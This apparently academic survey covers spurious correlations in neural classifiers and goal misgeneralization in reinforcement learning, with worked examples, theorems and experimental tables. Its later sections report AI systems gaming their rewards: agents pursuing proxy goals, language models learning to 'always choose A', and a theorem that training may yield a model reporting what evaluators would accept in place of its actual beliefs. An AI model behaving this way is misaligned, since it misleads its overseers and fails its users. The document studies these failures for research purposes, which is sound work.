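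Qiu and colleagues found that Spare and Just Train Twice identified the minority well in the parity task but poorly in the staircase task. In the staircase task and a harder set of joined images, the overlap between the examples either method selected and the true minority never exceeded one half (examples in both sets divided by examples in at least one), and worst-group accuracy did not improve. Waterbirds and similar benchmarks have spurious features much simpler than the invariant ones, so success on them may not carry over to other tasks.

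### Is the invariant feature missing or unused?

A network that classifies images by their background may have failed to learn shape, or it may represent shape but give it too little weight in its output. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argued that networks often learn the invariant feature well enough under standard training. Their method refits only the last layer of the trained network, using a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. Yang and colleagues compared this method with others, using balanced subsets of the training data for the refit.

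| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| Last layer refitted | 90.4% | 80.1% | 44.5% |
| Spare | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% |

A new last layer cannot recover information that the earlier layers discarded, so the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are good evidence that the networks already represented the bird and the hair. The gains were much smaller on UrbanCars, which has two spurious features (the background and an accompanying object). The network may have represented the cars poorly, or the balanced subset may have been too small to fit a good last layer.

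The division into separate sets of units helps explain why refitting works. Qiu and colleagues found that refitting mainly reduced the last-layer weights on units devoted to the spurious feature. It helped most early in training, when the network had begun to represent the invariant feature but its output still followed the spurious one. The units that learned XOR in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest the same explanation.

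In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Whether the invariant feature is missing probably depends on how many exceptions the network was trained on. In the theorem of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the minority is a vanishing share of the data and the invariant weights stay close to their random starting values, so a new last layer would have little invariant signal to use. In the experiment of Tsoy and Konstantinov, where digits and objects always matched, a linear classifier could recover the object only weakly from the network's last layer. Waterbirds has some exceptions, and a pretrained network also starts with features useful for recognizing birds.

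### Larger steps

Features compete through the gradient, so the way an optimizer uses the gradient could change which features a network learns. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained several kinds of network with different learning rates (step sizes), in most cases until they fitted all the training data. On coloured digits, joined images and other datasets, higher rates improved accuracy on test sets without the spurious correlation, up to the point where training became unstable. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA also improved. A high learning rate worked at least as well as changing the batch size, momentum or weight penalties.

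Barsbey and colleagues start with a network that already follows the spurious feature. Large steps quickly increase the size of its outputs, so it misclassifies minority examples with great confidence. Suppose 2.5% of a batch belongs to the minority. If majority margins are 1 and minority margins are $-1$, the minority's total loss is about a tenth of the majority's. At margins of 5 and $-5$, it is 19 times the majority's. They prove that the ratio of minority to majority loss can grow exponentially as the outputs increase. In their experiments, the highest share of the loss from minority examples during training correlated strongly with final test accuracy.

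The loss ratio exaggerates the minority's influence, because the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the output has magnitude at most 1. In this batch, when the majority examples have a margin of 5 and the minority examples have a margin of $-5$, the minority's total gradient is about 4 times the majority's in magnitude. With small steps, the spurious margin would stop growing at $\ln 39$, or about 3.7, where the two gradients cancel. A large step can overshoot this point, and the minority examples then dominate the next updates.

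This seems to conflict with the four-point dataset, where a step size of 100 left a large background weight for a million steps. With $B = 1$, the first step gave the minority a margin of 10, so there were no confident mistakes to correct. With $B = 2$ and $p = 0.9$, the first step moved the weights to $(50, 80)$, which gave the minority a margin of $-110$. Three more steps brought the weights to $(80, 20)$, which classify both groups correctly. Large steps therefore help in this example only if they first make the minority errors worse. But the background's contribution is still half as large as the shape's, and further training barely changes it.

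Barsbey and colleagues also report that higher learning rates made predictions on CIFAR and ImageNet depend less on image backgrounds. They suggest that hidden spurious correlations explain part of the known benefit of large learning rates on ordinary tasks. The evidence is mostly correlational, and they say they lack an end-to-end explanation.

### Smaller batches and other optimizers

Small batches make each gradient step noisier. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, model the effect as a game in which each training example is a player with two strategies. Under one, its gradient mainly trains an invariant subnetwork, and under the other, a shortcut subnetwork. Its payoff is the resulting reduction in its own loss. Each strategy has its highest payoff when the other examples in the batch also use it. The payoff can be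 higher when all examples use the invariant strategy than when all use the shortcut strategy, but the shortcut strategy has the higher payoff in an evenly mixed batch.

With rare random switches between strategies, full-batch training provably ends with every example on the shortcut strategy, while training on random small batches ends with every example on the invariant one. A few examples that have switched to the invariant strategy can land in the same small batch and receive its full payoff, which helps the strategy spread. The proofs assume that the two subnetworks already exist and that strategies spread according to their payoffs, so they offer a possible mechanism more than a description of gradient descent.

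The experiment on coloured digits only weakly supports this account. After full-batch training, the examples' gradients grouped by colour, and after training with batches of 128 they grouped by digit. Test accuracies were 97.10% and 98.06%, respectively, but the test data had the same colour correlation as the training data, so these figures do not measure reliance on colour. The XOR theorem shows the spurious feature dominating under mini-batch training, but this does not contradict the account because the theorem's batches are large enough to make the noise negligible.

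Comparisons of update rules give even less consistent results. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared Adam, Muon and stochastic gradient descent with momentum on small networks. In one task, the label was the product of one of three pairs of hidden signs. The relevant pair varied between examples, and the rarest was used in 10% of them. The inputs also included a spurious cue and irrelevant noise. Another task had neither, and its label was the product of many hidden signs.

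| Test accuracy | Momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest pair | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Rarest pair, weights from background noise frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |
| Product of 10 signs | 84.8% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| Product of 11 signs | 63.4% | 55.8% | 52.3% |

Muon did best on the rarest pair but worst on the long products. Its advantage on the rarest pair disappeared when Zhang and Liu froze the first-layer weights from the background noise at their starting values, so that noise still entered the network but training couldn't adapt those weights to it. All three optimizers then did much better, so fitting the noise had hurt their performance more than the choice of optimizer had.

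In a third task, which had many irrelevant inputs and no spurious cue, accuracy on the hardest examples was about 50% with all 20 optimizer settings. Freezing the weights from the irrelevant inputs during training raised accuracy to about 70% for each of the three main optimizers, but removing those inputs after ordinary training did not help. In a fourth task, which combined irrelevant inputs with several spurious cues, accuracy on the hardest examples stayed near chance even when Zhang and Liu removed all inputs unrelated to the true rule.

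## From spurious features to wrong goals

Reinforcement learning can fail in a way that closely resembles a classifier's reliance on the background. It trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by making actions that lead to reward more likely. In a new environment, the agent may stay competent but pursue something that only accompanied the reward in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

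### The CoinRun agent

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the hazards and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

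An agent that runs to the end of a level sometimes picks up the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of altered levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and suggests that the standard agent may simply have been better at avoiding hazards. The success rate can therefore hide misgeneralization, much as average accuracy can hide reliance on the background.

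Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as an agent getting low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare how probable the agent's path is under a policy (a rule that turns observations into actions) that pursues some goal and under one that pursues none. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal when it walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck after its starting point changed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward. The test also requires too much computation to use in complex environments.

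The same behaviour can fit several goals. The CoinRun agent might have learned to run right or to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, which predicts future reward, gave its highest values just in front of the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies, and the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's predictions.

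### Features and goals

The terms for classifiers translate to this setting as follows.

| Photographs of cows and camels | CoinRun |
|---|---|
| Invariant feature: the animal's shape | Intended goal: reach the coin |
| Spurious feature: the background | Proxy goal: reach the right-hand end |
| Majority group: animals on their usual ground | Levels with the coin at the end |
| Minority group: animals on the wrong ground | Levels with the coin elsewhere |
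| Standard training: minimize average loss | Maximize average reward |

In the original experiment, the agreement rate $p$ was 1, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. In a maze task, however, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the reward's location until it varied over quite a large region.

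### An argument for expecting proxies

The models in the earlier sections suggest this argument:

1. Among behaviours that earn high reward, training favours whichever costs least in weight norm, training time or complexity.
2. The proxy often costs less than the intended goal.
3. Episodes that distinguish the two are rare in training.
4. The proxy will therefore often shape the agent's behaviour.

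The obvious objection to the claim about cost is that the supporting theorems concern classifiers trained on labelled examples, and reinforcement learning updates the weights differently. But reinforcement learning has a bias of its own among equally rewarded behaviours. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, consider a model that mixes several fixed policies, where training changes only the shares $w_i$. Let $r^*$ be the highest expected reward of any policy and $\bar R$ the current average. For two policies $i$ and $j$ that both earn $r^*$, exact gradient ascent gives

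$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar R).$$

The policy with the larger share extends its lead over the other as long as the average reward can rise. For example, suppose a model initially follows the proxy 20% of the time and the intended goal 10% of the time, and otherwise does something useless. By the time the average reward reaches 99% of the maximum, the proxy's share is about 92% and the intended goal's is 7%, even though both always earned full reward. A proxy that the agent finds early therefore has a growing advantage over the intended goal.

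The claim that the agent learns the proxy more easily is harder to defend, because researchers usually decide which goal was easier to learn after seeing what the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained maze agents to reach coloured shapes, but theirs usually followed shape more than colour. Without a measure of how easily each agent learns each feature, nobody could have predicted both results.

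Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy is easier to learn if the agent meets it more often than the reward. In their keys-and-chests task, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the CoinRun agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all. We would expect this if the end of the level was easier to learn and the coin then added nothing.

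The rarity of distinguishing episodes may matter less than the argument assumes. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that once a network has learned a shortcut well, minority examples contribute a larger share of the gradient, which can be enough for a capable network to overcome its simplicity bias. The same shift occurs in the four-point dataset, but the background weight takes a long time to become negligible. A small example shows that this can take even longer in reinforcement learning.

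### A choice between two actions

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor and moves once, either left or right. It gets a reward of 1 if it goes towards the coin and 0 otherwise. Let $x_{\text{inv}}$ be $+1$ if the coin is on the right and $-1$ if it is on the left, and define $x_{\text{sp}}$ the same way for the end wall. The coin and the wall are on the same side with probability $p$. The agent goes right with probability $s(w_{\text{inv}}x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}x_{\text{sp}})$, where $s(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function.

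Let $a = w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}$ be the majority margin and $b = w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}}$ the minority margin. The expected reward is then $p\,s(a) + (1-p)\,s(b)$. Training by exact policy gradient increases this quantity in small steps along its gradient, which gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2p\,s(a)(1-s(a)), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,s(b)(1-s(b)).$$

If both weights start at zero, the solutions satisfy

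$$a + \sinh a = pt, \qquad b + \sinh b = (1-p)t,$$

where $\sinh a = (e^a - e^{-a})/2$. For large $t$, the margins are close to $\ln(2pt)$ and $\ln(2(1-p)t)$. Half their difference is the weight on the wall, which again approaches $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.10 for $p = 0.9$.

| Time $t$ | Chance of reward, coin and wall on same side | Chance of reward, opposite sides | Coin weight | Wall weight | Wall weight divided by coin weight | Same ratio for the four-point classifier |
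|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 93% | 62% | 1.53 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 94% | 3.91 | 1.22 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 6.37 | 1.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1 million | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The wall weight rises to about 1.27 before falling back towards 1.10, whereas the background weight in the four-point classifier only rises. In the classifier, an example's pull weakens as soon as its margin is positive. For the wall weight, the factor $s(a)(1-s(a))$ hardly changes at first, so the majority gets further ahead of the minority.

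The two kinds of training differ more when the agent is wrong. An example that a classifier gets badly wrong has a nearly full-strength effect on the weights, because the label gives the right answer. An agent learns about the right action only by trying it. If $s(b)$ is close to zero, the agent rarely tries that action, and $s(b)(1-s(b))$ is close to zero too.

This matters when the wall signal is strong. With the wall's position coded as $\pm 2$ and $p = 0.9$, the chance of going to the coin when the wall is on the other side first falls from 50% to about 19%, and doesn't return to 50% until about $t = 40$. A classifier trained on the same inputs with the logistic loss returns to a minority margin of zero by about $t = 9$. *Connect the Dots* (2026) derives a related result for two contexts of unequal frequency. The policy develops a general preference for the action that suits the more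 common context, and may choose that action in both contexts for a long time.

This example is only an illustration. The features are given, each episode consists of one choice, and the gradient is exact. A real agent has to estimate the gradient from a limited number of episodes, and may by chance see no successful exceptions.

Similar equations predict the behaviour of some trained agents. Brown and Young trained 298 maze agents to reach one object, or two different objects in sequence, and then let them choose between pairs of objects that included new colours and shapes. In their model, an object's value is a weighted sum of its features, and the probability of reaching it is the logistic function of that value. A table of constants sets how quickly training on each feature changes the weights, and this speed is a form of availability. The model has 57 adjustable constants, shared by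 all agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. After Brown and Young fitted the constants to agents trained on one goal, the model also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two.

The agents' preferences also showed competition between features. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agents learned to value the second goal's other feature less. They also continued to value features of the first goal after training on the second. However, Brown and Young used one architecture and one random seed per agent, and a version of the model that ignored the order of training did nearly as well.

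### How many exceptions are enough?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a distinguishing episode without relying on input features. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze with the cheese in a certain place. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than $C$. The share of $C$-distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and a larger $\beta$ in deployment.

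Their Theorem 1 assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within $\epsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha \le \epsilon$, one such policy pursues the proxy optimally in deployment, and its true return there is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. In training, this policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, a policy could lose at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.5 in deployment.

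The theorem shows that a misgeneralizing policy can look nearly optimal, but not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they do not model inductive bias. The argument about cost would have to show that training finds such a policy.

They propose minimizing the worst-case expected regret instead. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the policy's return. During training, an adversary picks the levels where regret is highest. Theorem 2 states that a policy within $\epsilon$ of the minimum worst-case regret is within $\epsilon$ of the best true return under any distribution over the same levels. The proof is that if the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within $\epsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ in every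 level.

In their experiments, a simulated mouse moved through generated mazes. Depending on the task, the proxy was the corner where the cheese usually was, a dish that usually held the cheese, or keys that opened chests. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agent misgeneralized in the corner and keys tasks until about 10% of levels distinguished the proxy from the true goal. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. Much longer training made the agent slightly more robust in the dish task, which fits the two-action example, where the wall weight slowly declines relative to the coin weight.

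The regret-based methods mostly handled rarer exceptions because they trained on them more often. In the corner task, all of them generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most flexible method, which also edits levels to make new ones, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But this required the exact best possible return. When the method estimated it from the highest return seen so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys task. Agents rarely got a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better they could have done.

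Both theory and experiments assume that distinguishing levels are available and correctly rewarded. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this assumption fails. Developers want a system that honestly reports its beliefs, including beliefs about things they cannot observe. An alternative policy gives the answers that a human evaluator would judge true. If evaluations are always correct during training, both policies get full reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour can guarantee the honest policy. The minority group is empty here, and the developers cannot fill it without knowing the facts they are asking about. Which policy emerges then depends on the learner's biases, which the theorem does not predict.

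### Language models rewarded for a correlated cue

Several experiments from 2026 train language models on tasks where following a cue earns the same reward as the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on 1,266 four-option mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on new problems with shuffled options. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 99% of the time and got 26% right, compared with 67% for the same model trained with shuffled options. The accuracy of the larger Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%.

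Many of these models could still do the mathematics. According to a judge model, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned to the correct answer but selected the wrong option in 66% of cases, compared with 6% after training with shuffled options. Similarly, the networks in the last-layer experiments had learned the invariant feature but gave it too little weight.

The largest Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. They may have solved them so reliably beforehand that "always choose A" offered little extra reward. The result of Barzdukas and colleagues implies that training would then reinforce whichever behaviour was already more common. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the Llama model was also good at the problems and still switched to the shortcut. The experiments suggest that the intended behaviour can be the easier one for a model that has already learned it.

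Further training with shuffled options removed the shortcut unevenly. In two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs, the model still chose A on about 84% of questions from a small test on other subjects.

*Spurious Tool Use* varied how strongly the cue correlated with the rewarded behaviour. The agent could search the web or run Python code. During training, an instruction about answer format appeared mainly with factual questions, which benefit from a search.

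| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Extra searches on mathematics questions due to the cue |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |

The cue still had a clear effect when a fifth of the cued questions were exceptions, far more than the 2% that helped in CoinRun. One possible reason is that many of the exceptions did not count as distinguishing levels, because an unnecessary search often leaves the final answer correct and the shortcut goes unpenalized. Subtracting reward for each unnecessary tool call almost eliminated the extra searches. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

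The agent formed the association only for the tool it had learned to use well. Its mathematics had barely improved in training, and pairing code-related cues with mathematics questions led to little unnecessary use of Python. The choice of cue also mattered, since pairing code-related cues with factual questions increased unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

Training can also strengthen or remove a model's existing dependence on a spurious feature. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning, with a cue that either predicted the human rating or was unrelated to it, to rate image quality. Models trained with a predictive cue rated images more accurately than the controls when the cue still predicted the rating, but less accurately when it was reversed. Some models already responded to the cues before this training. Training with unrelated cues largely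 removed this response, while predictive cues increased it.

In an extreme case, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to behave in one of two ways, either answering questions labelled A and refusing those labelled B, or the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, and lowered it to zero when the same questions were labelled B. They built both behaviours into the model, so the experiment shows that reward can select between existing policies, but not that such policies arise naturally.

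### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

A goal is more than an input feature because an agent with a goal chooses different actions in different situations to reach the same end, while a classifier's weight on the background changes one output. "Always choose A" is a fixed response that involves no planning, so these language-model experiments are better evidence about correlated rewards than about goals. It is also hard to show that an agent has a particular goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that observers can identify a goal from behaviour under strong assumptions, such as full observability and optimal action, but these are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

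In the classifier theorems, the training examples do not depend on the classifier's predictions. But an agent's actions determine what it sees next, so the agreement rate between the goal and the proxy can change as its policy changes. An agent that always heads for the end of the level may rarely visit places where it could collect a coin and learn that the coin, not the end, earns the reward.

In the two-action example, the coin weight rises from the start, but learning can behave differently when rewards depend on a sequence of actions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a problem with many steps in which the policy's preference for the best action falls for a long time in some states, even with exact gradients. The best action in those states leads to high reward only if the agent also acts well afterwards, which it has not yet learned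 to do. The earlier theorems about margins, norms and group sizes cover neither this kind of delay nor an agent that plans.
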